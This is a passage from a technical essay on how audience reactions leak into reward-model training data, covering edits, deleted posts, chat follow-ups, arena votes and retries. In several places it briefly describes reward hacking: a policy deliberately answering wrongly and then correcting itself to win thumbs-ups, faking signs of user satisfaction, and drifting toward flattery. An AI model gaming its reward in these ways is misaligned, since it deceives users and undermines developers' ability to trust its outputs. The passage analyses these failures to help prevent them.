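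### Notices from moderators and bots

Text that neither the author nor the readers wrote can also reveal a story's score. In an earlier version of the r/WritingPrompts data, many of the low-scoring "stories" were copies of a template about removed submissions. The sequence "reddit com r", a fragment of a web link, occurred 10,834 times in the low-scoring half and 2,126 times in the high-scoring half. The researchers dropped all 1,957 rows stating that a submission had been removed, all of which were low-scoring.

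That is about 4% of the low-scoring half at the time, so the notice alone would have had an AUC of about 0.52, compared with 0.506 for the edit marker. The direct harm to a policy would have been small, because a story generator is unlikely to write removal notices. But the notices took up places that real low-scoring stories could have filled, and made the task look slightly easier than it was.

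The most extreme figure comes from mathlib, a library of mathematics written in the proof language Lean. Contributors propose changes as pull requests, and maintainers decide whether to merge them. A bot called Bors merges the accepted requests and adds "[Merged by Bors]" to the start of their titles. With the prefix included, titles predicted merging with an AUC of 0.978.

The researchers needed the prefix to work out which requests had succeeded, so they deleted it from the titles only after using it, along with GitHub's merge date and a "ready-to-merge" tag, to set the labels. The deletion took two attempts because Bors had merged 18 requests twice, which gave their titles two prefixes, and the first rule removed only one.

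After the deletion, a title-only model still had an AUC of 0.794. Much of the remaining signal seems to have come from the kind of request and its date. The researchers then dropped drafts, tests, requests with no engagement, and requests from outsiders, which lowered the AUC to about 0.62. When they kept only new features proposed since the start of 2025, the AUC fell to 0.566. In the final version of the task, the model is given only the code changes.

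A missing edit can be just as revealing as an edit. In the researchers' wider collection of GitHub projects, about 1.6% of pull request titles contained a flag such as "[WIP]" (work in progress) or "do not merge". Maintainers merged only 7% of the requests marked "do not merge", compared with 86% overall. Authors normally remove such a flag once the work is ready, so a flag that remains when the data is collected suggests that the work was never ready. The researchers removed the flags and kept the requests.

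The researchers also found 66 requests in this collection with "merged by Bors" in the title and a label of "rejected". The labels were based on GitHub's merge status, which did not register the bot's merges. A model trained on these rows would have learned to associate the notice of acceptance with rejection, so they corrected the labels.

### Edits to a post that two answers share

Some datasets compare two replies to the same post, so it matters whether an edit is in the post or in a reply. According to its documentation, the Stanford Human Preferences Dataset includes only posts that nobody had edited. This filter is useful because an edit to the post can favor one reply. A general "thanks, everyone" can't, because it appears above both replies, but a more specific edit can. In the documentation's example, the post is a question about taking raspberries apart, and one of the two replies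 suggests an enzyme. If the asker had added "EDIT: the enzyme worked!", the edit would have shown which reply to prefer.

The documentation lists no such rule for replies, even though a reward model learns to score them. A reply qualifies if its score is at least 2 and its author is not a moderator, the original poster or a deleted user. A reply that ends with thanks for an award can therefore stay in the data, usually paired with a reply that has no such line. The builders say they kept other preprocessing to a minimum.

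The preferred reply must be the later of the two, so its author had less time to edit it, which should weaken the leak. On Mathematics Stack Exchange, by contrast, the better-scoring answer is usually the older one. If edit markers turned out to be more common among the preferred replies, age could not be the explanation, but the documentation doesn't include such a count. The builders trained two preference models on this data and Anthropic's HH-RLHF, and they recommend using them as reward models. The larger one picks the preferred text in 72.8% of test comparisons.

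For its 2020 experiment in summarizing Reddit posts, OpenAI discarded posts whose titles began with some form of "Edit" or "Update". It did this because such posts are usually sequels that a reader can't follow without the original, not to keep audience reactions out of the data. The training labels came from hired labelers, who chose between two summaries of the same post, and not from Reddit votes. An "EDIT:" in the body of a post could remain after filtering, but it would be in the input for both summaries, so it wouldn't indicate which one the labeler preferred.

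### Silent edits

Most of these precautions depend on a visible marker. Yet of the 50 Stack Overflow posts that Baltes and colleagues read, only 11 (22%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13% to 35%) documented the edit in the text, for instance with "EDIT:". A search for markers would have missed about four out of five. The researchers had picked posts in which a comment and an edit came close together, so these edits are the kind most likely to be reactions. The proportion could be different on Reddit, because Stack Overflow keeps a public history of each post, which gives its users less need to explain what they changed.

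Many silent edits probably improve the text. In 30 of the 50 posts the edit added or modified code, and in 10 the researchers classified the comments as bug reports. For edits like these, the main concern is whether people voted on the version in the dataset. On Stack Overflow most voters probably did, since most first edits come within a day and votes can accumulate for years. On Reddit, a joke or a moral dilemma may get nearly all its votes in a few hours, so if the author edits it the next day, nearly all the votes were for the earlier version.

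Pull requests have the same weakness. When a researcher downloads the code changes after a request has been merged or rejected, they normally include the revisions reviewers asked for. A merged request may therefore look careful partly because the reviewers were interested enough to ask for changes.

Additions that authors don't mark as edits can also leak audience reactions by making the text longer. Stack Overflow posts tend to gain blocks of text and code over time. In the ChangeMyView data, Tan and colleagues could pick the winning argument about 60% of the time from the number of words in the challengers' opening replies. If some challengers expanded their argument once the poster showed interest, part of the extra length was a result of persuasion rather than a cause. In another test, the researchers cut the longer reply to the length of the shorter one, which removed the advantage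 of length. This would also have removed many late additions, if people mostly add things at the end.

Authors sometimes delete the text that drew downvotes. Suppose someone writes a helpful reply that ends with an insult, gets twenty downvotes and quietly deletes the insult. The dataset then contains a helpful, polite reply with a low score. This mismatch between votes and text is not label leakage, but it teaches the reward model to penalize the wrong words.

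### Deleted texts

Authors can also delete a post or comment entirely. The filters in *I understand your perspective* removed 475 posts (2.3%) and 66,783 comments (5.3%) from the ChangeMyView corpus, including deleted, missing and very short texts. Tan and colleagues had already excluded discussions whose original poster no longer had an account. These figures don't show how many people deleted something because of downvotes, since they also cover removals by moderators and users who left Reddit for unrelated reasons.

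Dropping deleted texts is sensible, since the word "[deleted]" would otherwise become a clue to the score. But if unpopular texts are more likely to be deleted, the low-scoring texts that remain are a biased sample. Suppose a certain flaw occurs in 10% of low-scoring posts and 2% of high-scoring ones. A model that scored posts by their log-odds of success would subtract 1.7 points for the flaw. If half of the flawed low-scoring posts are deleted, and no others are, the penalty falls to 1.0, which is too small for a flaw that led people to delete their posts.

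Collectors can rarely recover a comment's original text afterwards. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* lists 333,834 removed comments from r/WritingPrompts, and at the time of writing the researchers had recovered the original text of 414, or about 0.1%. They have since been running a program that saves new comments as they appear.

Authors can also delete text because a novel succeeds. On RoyalRoad, a site for serialized novels, authors who sign an exclusive deal with a service such as Amazon's Kindle Unlimited often have to take chapters down, and the site then marks the novel as a "stub". One study used this mark as its label for commercial success. Because the current pages of successful novels were missing chapters, the researchers took opening chapters from the earliest archived copies they could find, for successful and unsuccessful novels alike. They also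 checked for mentions of Kindle, Amazon and the funding site Patreon, which turned up in 27% of one group and 22% of the other. None of their models could predict from the archived chapters, better than chance, which novels would get a deal.

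## Follow-up messages in chat logs

People don't usually edit a chatbot's answer after reading it. But the user's next message goes into the log directly below it, and users often say there what they thought of the answer. A developer who turns chat logs into training data therefore has to decide where to end each transcript.

### One log, three inputs

In an invented log, a user asks how many kilometers there are in 26 miles. The chatbot divides where it should have multiplied and answers 16. The user writes "that's wrong", and the chatbot apologizes and answers 42. The user writes "thanks" and clicks the thumbs-up button.

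Call the user's messages $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$, and the two answers $a_1$ and $a_2$. The thumbs-up is a verdict on $a_2$. The complaint can also serve as a verdict on $a_1$, if the developer converts it into a label. The log could then supply any of these training examples:

| Input to the reward model | Label | Reaction to the judged answer in the input |
|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript: $u_1, a_1, u_2, a_2, u_3$ | Thumbs-up for $a_2$ | "Thanks" |
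| Transcript cut at the first answer: $u_1, a_1$ | Negative for $a_1$, from the complaint | None |
| Second answer with its history: $u_1, a_1, u_2, a_2$ | Thumbs-up for $a_2$ | None |

Giving the reward model the whole transcript leaks the user's reaction. The user wrote "Thanks" because they liked $a_2$, and no such message will exist when the reward model scores a new answer. The policy can't write the user's next message, but it can write "Glad that helped!", and a reward model that has learned to give high scores to signs of a happy user might reward that too.

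The transcript cut at $a_1$ is clean, because the complaint appears only as the label.

The second answer with its history also respects the observation cutoff, because everything in the input existed when the chatbot wrote $a_2$, and a policy in the same position would read the same complaint. Deleting the complaint would make things worse, since the chatbot would then be apologizing for no apparent reason. But the thumbs-up depends on the earlier failure. A user who has just seen 16 may be more grateful for 42 than one who got 42 straight away. Or users who have complained once may be harder to please from then on, and the reward model could learn to give lower scores to every answer that follows a complaint.

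How much this matters depends on the training method. Suppose the reward for answer $y$ after history $x$ is $r(x,y) = g(x) + h(x,y)$. If two answers share a history, $g$ cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. It also drops out of the optimal policy under a KL penalty with coefficient $\lambda$, because it multiplies every answer's weight by the same factor, $e^{g(x)/\lambda}$.

The effect of conversation history on ratings no longer cancels out if the developer trains the policy on whole conversations, because the first answer then affects the history for later answers. Suppose users click thumbs-up on 4% of answers that are right the first time and on 10% of corrected answers (both figures are invented). If more than 40% of users point out errors, a policy rewarded for each thumbs-up scores higher by getting the first answer wrong and then correcting it.

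People working on voice assistants separated these tasks before chatbots were common. *Offline and Online Satisfaction Prediction in Open-Domain Conversational Systems* (Choi, Ahmadvand and Agichtein, 2019) describes a model that could predict a user's satisfaction either from the complete conversation (offline) or after each turn (online). A reward model needs the online version, which used no information from later turns and computed even running totals, such as the number of words so far, only up to the current turn.

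A user's complaint can greatly change a reward model's scores. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, took 1,000 excerpts from chat logs in which the user had reacted badly to an answer, and had an off-the-shelf reward model compare that answer with the chatbot's next one. Given only the original question, the reward model preferred the next answer 25% of the time. When they added the user's complaint to the question, the figure rose to 58% for the same pairs of answers.

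The figure is probably only 25% because a reply to a complaint often makes little sense without the complaint. But if the prompt includes the complaint, the reward model scores the original answer as if the chatbot had written it after being corrected, which is unfair to that answer. A developer who pairs $a_1$ with $a_2$ therefore has no prompt that suits both.

### One verdict for several turns

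On Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing language models, a user sends a message to two anonymous models, reads both replies, and can continue the conversation with both before voting. LMSYS (2023), the research group behind the site, released 33,000 of these conversations. Each record has the names of the two models, the full text of both conversations and a single vote.

Suppose a user asks two models to convert a distance from miles to kilometers. Model A answers 42 and model B answers 16. The user replies "no, it's about 42", which goes to both models, and later votes for A. The reply makes sense as a correction of B's answer but not of A's, which was already 42. A reward model given both full transcripts can use this mismatch to identify the wrong answer without doing the conversion.

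The revealing message comes before the last answers, so deleting the text after them would leave it in. Cutting both transcripts after the first answers would remove it, but the vote may have depended partly on later answers, which would then be missing from the data.

Most arena votes don't raise this problem because the user votes without sending a follow-up. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which accompanied a 2025 release of 140,000 conversations from the site, classifies 17.8% of new prompts as multi-turn, counting only the first vote in each session. The analysis doesn't cover how often a follow-up favors one side.

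The site's May 2025 redesign created another way for votes to leak into the text. Users can now continue the conversation after voting, with two newly drawn models that both receive the winning answer from the previous round in their context. After a tie, or a vote that both answers were bad, each new model instead receives the previous answer from its own side. The context therefore reveals the previous vote, because if both sides contain the same previous answer, that answer won.

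Whether a follow-up message leaks the result depends on which vote the developer wants to predict. The released data has one row per vote, and the `full_conversation` field includes the context from all earlier rounds. For the second vote, that context is legitimate because both models had it when they answered. But a developer who grouped the rows by session and used the longest transcript to predict the first vote would be giving the reward model the result. About 70% of votes are the first in their session, so keeping only those would be a simple precaution, though it would discard nearly a third of the data.

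Earlier votes also seem to affect later ones. According to LMArena, all of Google's Gemini models won less often after the first vote in a session. When the previous winner was also a Gemini model, the decline was much smaller for Gemini 2.5 Pro and smaller still for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better in later rounds than in the first. A model's chance of winning a later round can depend on which model's answer the user chose before, which a reader can't tell from the two new answers alone.

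In the PRISM dataset, collected in 2023 from 1,500 people in 75 countries, participants rated up to four answers to their opening message, and the highest-rated model then handled the rest of the conversation. At each later turn, they rated two answers from that same model. These two answers share a history, so comparing them is fair. But the history includes the winning opening answer, so anyone using the complete conversation to predict the opening ratings would have the winner in the input.

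### When one model's failure helps another

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, measured whether people's reactions to one model affect their ratings of others. In the study, 530 of the original participants talked to four models at once in side-by-side panels and rated each conversation from 0 to 100 at the end. Occasionally a panel displayed an error message instead of an answer, which let the researchers test whether a failure in one panel changed the ratings in the other three.

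In conversations without errors, a model's rating rose slightly, by 1.69 points for each other model that had failed on its first turn. Failures on later turns had no detectable effect (−0.31 points, p = 0.22). A model that failed on its own first turn lost about 56 points. Kirk and colleagues considered the boost to its rivals small enough to leave out of their main analysis.

The boost is less negligible compared with the gap between the study's two best models, which was 1.46 points. One was trained on each participant's own earlier ratings and the other on everyone's. But first-turn errors affected only 3.2% of conversations, so with three competing models for each model, the average boost is about 0.16 points.

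Like herding, this affects the ratings and not the text. The failures in the study were technical, such as a message that no processor was available. A fluent wrong answer might affect the other models' ratings less, or more if the user noticed the mistake only by comparing panels.

The design of the study also allowed reactions to enter the text. Participants chose how much to write to each model, so a favorite could end up with a longer transcript. Kirk and colleagues recognized that this made it hard to tell whether people like long answers or talk longer with models they already like. They therefore relied on the length of each model's first response, which was written before the participant could react. Each additional 100 characters in that response raised by a factor of 1.57 the odds that a participant would choose it.

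The amount people write is only a weak sign of what they prefer. The model participants wrote to first and the model they wrote to most each matched the favorite in their ratings and rankings about 30 to 39% of the time. With four models, chance alone would produce a match about 25% of the time.

Users' reactions may also influence what the model writes next. Kirk and colleagues had a language model score each message for sycophancy on a scale from 1 to 10. Each extra point in a user's message was associated with 0.15 extra points in the model's next answer, after controlling for the model's previous score. This association may not be causal. If it is, a pleased user would get slightly more flattering answers, and a reward model trained on the final ratings could attribute the user's earlier approval to that flattery.

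### How often users react

Liu and colleagues looked for reactions in two large collections of chat logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from the arena site, and WildChat comes from a service that gave people free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for their logs. The researchers read 109 conversations and labeled each user message after the first as positive feedback, no feedback, or one of four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error with a correction, and asking for something missing.

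In WildChat, 30 of 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of 86 messages from the fifth onward. In the arena conversations, the figures were 43 of 74 and 24 of 25. The arena figures overstate the usual rate because those conversations came from an earlier study that had labeled feedback in them. Positive feedback was rare in both collections.

In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) report a very different figure for WildChat. They had a language model classify the follow-ups in a sample of 10,000 exchanges. Only 18% contained feedback, with 17% of all follow-ups negative and 1% positive.

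Much of the gap probably comes from different definitions. Liu and colleagues count "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as negative feedback, because the first plot evidently fell short. Peng and colleagues told their classifier to require strong, explicit evidence and to treat a follow-up question without a clear attitude as neutral. They also regard a relevant follow-up question as a possible sign of interest, and therefore of satisfaction. The same message could therefore be labeled a complaint in one dataset and mild praise in another. The lower figure is a better guide to how often an obvious complaint would leak into a reward model given whole transcripts, and the higher one to how often the user's next message reveals anything about the answer.

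Subtler reactions are hard to detect with software. Liu and colleagues prompted GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, with examples and complete conversations. It found 35.9% of the messages that human readers had marked as feedback, and 61.1% of the messages it flagged were feedback. On short excerpts that always ended in a reaction, it found 69.2%. The human readers agreed well but not perfectly on whether a message was feedback, with a kappa of 0.70 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement).

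A correctly identified reaction can still be a poor measure of a response's quality. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. The researchers read examples and found users praising the chatbot for complying with requests it should have refused. A developer who uses praise as a label will train on these examples even if every transcript is cut in the right place.

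### Mixed results from training on the reactions

Liu and colleagues then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on these reactions in several ways. The simplest was KTO, which trains a model directly on answers marked good or bad, here according to the user's follow-up. In the other versions, GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers for the small models to imitate, using either the question alone or the question together with the original answer and the user's complaint.

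GPT-4 then scored the models' answers on two tests. MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions that people wrote for the test, and WildBench has longer and harder requests from real users. The scores below are for models trained on WildChat logs, and the two tests use different scales.

| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
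| None (starting model) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Answers marked good or bad by follow-up (KTO) | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random questions | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to questions that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Mistral's large gains from the new answers mostly reflect the quality of GPT-4o-mini's writing, since random questions worked about as well as questions that had drawn complaints. Letting GPT-4o-mini read the complaint raised both models' scores on MT-Bench but lowered them on WildBench, where Vicuna ended up below its starting score. The pattern was the same with the arena logs, except that Mistral's MT-Bench score hardly changed.

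Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes follows those requests less closely. This is plausible because each training example contains a question and an answer that caters to a complaint, but not the complaint. If a user asked for a plot and then objected to its color, the model learns to choose the second color even though nothing in the request calls for it.

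### A reward model that never reads the follow-up

Peng and colleagues used follow-ups to train a reward model, WildReward, and kept them out of its input. They had an open model from OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b, read each follow-up and sort it into one of five levels: explicit rejection, error correction, neutral ambiguity, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. They dropped the neutral cases and numbered the rest from 1 to 4. The reward model's input is

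$$x = (c, q, s)$$

where $c$ is the earlier conversation, $q$ the user's latest request and $s$ the answer to it. The follow-up determines only the label $y$.

The log about miles and kilometers would therefore yield two examples. In the first, the answer 16 has a label of 1, from "that's wrong". In the second, the answer 42 has a label of 4, from "thanks", and the input includes the complaint because 42 responds to it. WildReward thus avoids the leak, but the second example is still tied to the earlier failure.

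The model learns the probability that the label exceeds each level, and its reward is the expected level:

$$R(x) = 1 + P(y>1 \mid x) + P(y>2 \mid x) + P(y>3 \mid x)$$

If these probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reward is 2.6. Because the reward applies to single answers, not pairs, nothing in training cancels the influence of the history.

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that a satisfied user may do nothing, and that some responses are more likely than others to get any reaction. Dropping the neutral cases avoids treating silence as disapproval, but it doesn't solve the second problem, because the reward model still learns only from responses that got a reaction.

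Positive feedback was scarce, so Peng and colleagues looked for more among the neutral cases. They relabeled a neutral case as positive if the user's request closely resembled another request within two turns that had positive feedback. This added about 12,310 positive examples, an increase of 29%. They checked the idea on 20 examples, and 18 supported it.

The relabeling lets a reaction to one answer decide the label of another. Suppose the user in the example had continued with "thanks, and 10 miles?", received an answer and moved on to a recipe. The similarity rule could relabel the 10-mile answer as positive, and the input would contain the "thanks" that helped produce that label. This isn't label leakage, because a policy would have the same history. But the reward model can learn that answers in friendly conversations are good, whatever they contain.

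Some of the labels may reflect the classifier's judgment rather than the user's. When a message is unclear, the classifier's instructions allow it to judge the answer itself and choose a positive label if the answer is excellent or a rejection if it is poor. This may have happened often, because positive examples were more common in the larger dataset than in the initial sample, which had one for every seventeen negatives. Adding 12,310 examples increased the positives by 29%, which implies about 42,000 beforehand, or roughly one for every three negatives in the final dataset of 186,000.

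When a chatbot correctly refused a dangerous request and the user complained, the complaint made the refusal look like a bad answer. Peng and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b to check whether the request was harmful and whether the chatbot had refused, and corrected about 572 labels, or 0.3% of the dataset. They then trained a smaller version of WildReward with and without these corrections. On test questions where refusing was right, the version trained with the corrections preferred the refusal 90.4% of the time, compared with 28.5% for the version trained without them.

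The corrections lowered accuracy on harmless questions, where the right choice was to help, from 97.0% to 72.0%. Still, a few hundred labels reversed the reward model's behavior on dangerous requests. This fits the earlier calculation that a reward model can give a rare feature a large bonus or penalty if the feature nearly always appears with the same verdict. It also suggests that refusals can't safely be ignored, even though Liu and colleagues had found that they made up less than 3% of answers and were about as common after praise as after complaints.

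WildReward did well on several standard tests in which a reward model must pick the better of two answers. These tests contain no follow-ups, so a model that depended on follow-ups would have done badly. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer tends to have the more attractive style, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 69.7%, against 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. On RewardBench it scored 86.0%, against 95.1% for the best of those eight.

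Another result is harder to interpret. On 948 answers from different conversations, WildReward was clearly better than conventional reward models at telling which ones users had reacted to well and which badly. But the conversation histories also differed, and a complaint early in a conversation may well predict another one later. WildReward could have gained some of its lead by recognizing unhappy users. Testing a version given only the history and the request would show how much, but Peng and colleagues report no such comparison.

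That concern doesn't apply to the final experiment, in which WildReward chose the best and worst of eight answers to the same prompt. Llama 3.1 8B was then trained on the resulting pairs. Llama's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when a conventional reward model chose the pairs.

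## Regenerated and corrected answers

A user who dislikes a chatbot's answer can ask for another or correct the text by hand. A developer who has both versions can treat the later one as preferred without asking anyone to compare them.

### What the model receives

In the invented log about miles and kilometers, the user typed "that's wrong". Many chat services also offer a retry button. In its simplest form, the button sends the same prompt again without the old answer, so the model's new answer can't include an apology for the 16 kilometers.

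If the user types "try again" instead of pressing a retry button, the model's input includes its old answer as well as the request. In *Manual Retry for Duo Chat Responses*, a proposal to add a retry button to a coding assistant, GitLab argues that typing the phrase is unreliable because the model may respond to it literally or drift from what the user meant.

Some regenerate buttons also send the model an instruction. Dartmouth's help page *How do I regenerate responses to my prompts?* lists "Try Again", "Add Details" and "More Concise", and explains that the interface passes the user's choice to the model. If the log keeps the original prompt and the new answer but not the choice, an answer that is short because the user clicked "More Concise" looks like a better answer to the original prompt. A reward model could then learn that people want short answers in general.

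People also retry by repeating a request. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a 2025 paper on training models from user conversations, has a category for repeated requests that contain no explanation. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for ideas for phone wallpaper prompts, then sends the request again with the word "Best" added. In another, a user receives 20 creative themes for a summer camp, then asks for 20 more. The paper counts this as a retry, but the user may have liked the themes.

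### What the log keeps

After a retry, the conversation is a tree, with two answers below the same user message. Most training data consists of linear transcripts, so someone has to choose one path through the tree.

*ChatGPT Export Format*, an independent guide to the files that ChatGPT users can download, describes each conversation as a network of messages with a pointer to the end of the current path. The guide mentions branches that arise when users edit a prompt, and a retried answer would fit the same structure. To produce a transcript, software follows the links back from the pointer to the first message, as the code in *Decoding Exported Data by Parsing conversations.json and/or chat.html* does. This leaves out messages on other branches, so the transcript would contain the second answer and no trace of the first. According to Portable AI Memory's *OpenAI / ChatGPT*, thumbs-up and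 thumbs-down ratings are in a separate file, so a rating of the first answer can remain in the export even when the transcript omits that answer.

What users see on screen doesn't reliably show what the company stores. In *Where are options for choosing better answers in ChatGPT?*, a post on OpenAI's forum, ZhurinovBeket complained that ChatGPT no longer kept numbered versions of a regenerated answer, so each new version replaced the last. But in *Conversation rewound after editing a prompt*, a user who could no longer see more than 300 messages in a conversation could still find them through search. OpenAI does not appear to have published how it uses abandoned branches of a conversation in training, if it does.

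Researchers collected training data from ShareGPT, a service for publishing ChatGPT conversations. At the time, ChatGPT numbered the versions of a message, so the copied text could begin with "2 / 2". One cleaning script for this data deletes the counter as noise. That prevents a reward model from learning what "2 / 2" means, but it may also remove the only evidence that the user asked for another try.

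Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built *WildChat* from the chat logs of a free service, where each request included the whole conversation so far. They joined 2.7 million exchanges into about a million conversations by matching these histories, along with IP addresses and browser details. They describe no field for retries. If a user submitted a prompt twice and continued from the second answer, later requests would include only that answer, and the first would presumably end up as the last message of a separate, shorter conversation.

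A researcher could search WildChat for such pairs by looking for two answers given to the same address for the same conversation history. Some matches would be false, because not all of the traffic came from people chatting. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in traffic in the later part of the enlarged dataset of 4.8 million conversations. Its main analysis uses only conversations from before September 2024 to avoid most of this activity.

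OpenAssistant, a dataset that volunteers wrote and rated, deliberately keeps branches where several volunteers replied to the same message. Other volunteers ranked the replies. The later replies weren't written to fix earlier ones, so the order of the replies shouldn't reveal which is better. The same is true when Google shows AI Studio users two answers to their prompt side by side and asks them to vote.

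### Why the second answer usually wins

Suppose 30% of a model's answers are bad, and users retry after 60% of bad answers and 5% of good ones. (These figures are invented.) Out of 1,000 first answers, 300 are bad and lead to 180 retries, while 700 are good and lead to 35. About 84% of the retried answers are therefore bad. The second answers come from the same model, so only 30% of them are bad.

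| First answer | Second answer | Share of retried pairs |
|---|---|---:|
| Bad | Good | 58.6% |
| Bad | Bad | 25.1% |
| Good | Good | 11.4% |
| Good | Bad | 4.9% |

The second answer is better in 59% of pairs and worse in 5%, although the model has not improved. This is regression to the mean, because users singled out the first answers for being bad, while the second answers were not selected.

The ratio of better to worse is exactly 12, and it doesn't depend on how good the model is. If a share $p$ of answers is bad, and users retry bad answers at rate $s_b$ and good ones at rate $s_g$, then

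$$\frac{P(\text{second better})}{P(\text{second worse})} = \frac{p\, s_b\,(1-p)}{(1-p)\, s_g\, p} = \frac{s_b}{s_g}$$

Here that is 60% divided by 5%. A model with only 3% bad answers would have the same ratio, but with fewer retries.

The calculation assumes that a second try is as likely to succeed as any other answer, which is too optimistic if some prompts are harder than others. Suppose half of all prompts are easy, with 10% bad answers, and half are hard, with 50%. The average is still 30%, but most retries now come from hard prompts. The second answer is better in 47% of pairs and worse in 4%, still a ratio of 12 to 1.

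Technical faults weaken the effect. OpenAI advises users to stop an answer that hangs and click "Regenerate", so some retries have nothing to do with what the answer said. If faults added five percentage points to both retry rates, the ratio would fall from 12 to 6.5. Faults can also make explicit verdicts unreliable. In the forum post *Extend*, a ChatGPT user describes regenerating answers because of server errors and then having to say whether the new response was "better or worse", with only an error message for comparison. Another user, in *Reinforcement learning by feedback improvement suggestion*, warns OpenAI that such users may judge the response's speed instead of its content.

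### From retry to preference

What a reward model learns from these pairs depends on how the winner is decided. If a person compares the two answers and picks at random when they are equally good, the second answer wins 77% of the time. If the developer skips the comparison and records every retry as "second preferred to first", the second answer always wins. That label is unsupported in the 41% of pairs where the second answer is equally good or worse.

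With a plain retry button, even the automatic label mostly adds noise. Nothing in the wording shows that an answer came second, so the reward model can learn only how retried answers differ from ordinary ones, which is roughly what the developer wants to know.

Automatic labels are risky when a feature appears only in second answers. Suppose the model can see its old answer, and half of its second answers open with an apology, while no first answers do. With automatic labels, an answer with an apology never loses to one without. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a larger bonus for apologizing then always fits the data slightly better, so the bonus has no upper limit. Its size depends on when training stops and on any penalty for extreme scores.

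If people compare the answers, the bonus for an apology is limited. It would be $\ln(77/23) = 1.2$ points from a reward model that couldn't judge quality at all, and zero from one that judged it perfectly, because an apology would win only half of the otherwise equal pairs. A real reward model would probably be somewhere in between. At 1.2 points and a KL coefficient of 0.2, the earlier formula predicts that an apology found in one answer per thousand would spread to 29% of answers, including answers to a user's first question, compared with 1.3% for the edit marker.

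### Retry labels in a commercial chatbot

Chai, an app in which people chat with fictional characters, has used regenerations to train reward models. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues labeled an answer as bad if the user had regenerated it and good otherwise. They scored each answer given the conversation so far, without pairing it with its replacement.

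This largely avoids the advantage of coming second. With the invented retry rates, 78.5% of both first and second answers get a good label if users are equally willing to retry each. But users may lose patience. If they were half as likely to retry a second answer, 89% of second answers would get a good label, and a reward model that learned to recognize second answers would score them about 0.8 points higher than first ones.

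Irvine and colleagues used the reward models to choose among several candidate answers, usually four, and tested the effect on live users. With 12 million training examples, retry labels lengthened the average conversation by 21%, while labels based on whether the user kept chatting lengthened it by 51%. In a separate 30-day test, however, retry labels raised user retention by 25% and the other labels raised it by 12%. Combining the two raised retention by 30%. Retries evidently contain useful information about what Chai's users want. The experiments did not test whether the reward models favored traits common in second answers.

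No published study appears to have measured that, or how often judges prefer second answers to first ones when they don't know the order. Chai's public dataset might help, since it contains 50 million partial conversations with a flag for regeneration and, in some cases, a star rating. If researchers could match replaced answers with their replacements, they could use the ratings to roughly compare the two. Outsiders have little other data, since according to Lambert no open model as of 2026 comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

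The closest published figure comes from a test by Liu and colleagues on typed complaints. A reward model that couldn't see the complaint scored the first answer higher in three out of four pairs, contrary to the label "second preferred to first". That doesn't contradict the 59% in the table, which isn't based on replies to complaints.

### Answers that users correct themselves

When a user edits a model's draft email before sending it, the developer has a record of the prompt $x$, the draft $y$ and the user's version $y'$. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) sets out three ways to learn from this record. The model can imitate $y'$, learn that $y'$ is preferable to $y$, or learn to reduce the amount of editing.

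Imitation works best if the edited text is close to ideal. Users often stop editing when a draft is good enough, so $y'$ may be better than $y$ but still mediocre. Treating the two versions as a preference pair avoids presenting $y'$ as an ideal answer, but it creates a problem similar to the one with apologies. As Misra and colleagues point out, both answers in an ordinary preference pair come from the model, while here one comes from the model and the other from the user's edits. The edited text is always preferred, so any typos, nicknames and phone numbers that users add would always be in the preferred answer.

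Unedited drafts have no effect on training in the preference method, because $y'$ and $y$ are identical and their terms in the DPO formula cancel. The cost method gives these drafts a perfect score, which is reasonable if the user sent the draft unchanged, but not if the user gave up and threw it away.

To analyze these methods, Misra and colleagues assume that users are more likely to change a worse text into a better one than the reverse, in a fixed proportion:

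$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}$$

Here $q(y' \mid x,y)$ is the probability that a user turns $y$ into $y'$, and $\pi^*$ is the ideal policy. The Bradley-Terry model follows from this assumption. But the right-hand side depends only on the two texts and $x$, so the assumption can fail when a user has information that isn't available to the model.

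Suppose a user checks a calendar and changes "see you soon" to "see you Thursday at 3". Imitating the edit would teach the model to invent appointments, unless the calendar was part of its input $x$, in which case the edit would be a good target. A useful test is whether someone who saw only $x$ could have known to make the change. Corrected arithmetic passes, as does a fix for code that crashes on an empty list.

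Matters of taste are harder to classify, because an edit may improve the text for only one person or occasion. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people who edited a language model's drafts rated their own versions about 0.56 standard deviations closer to their personal style and 0.53 more usable. Those ratings don't show that anyone else would prefer the edited versions. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) points out that people may want different outputs for the same prompt, so any single style leaves some of them with editing to do.

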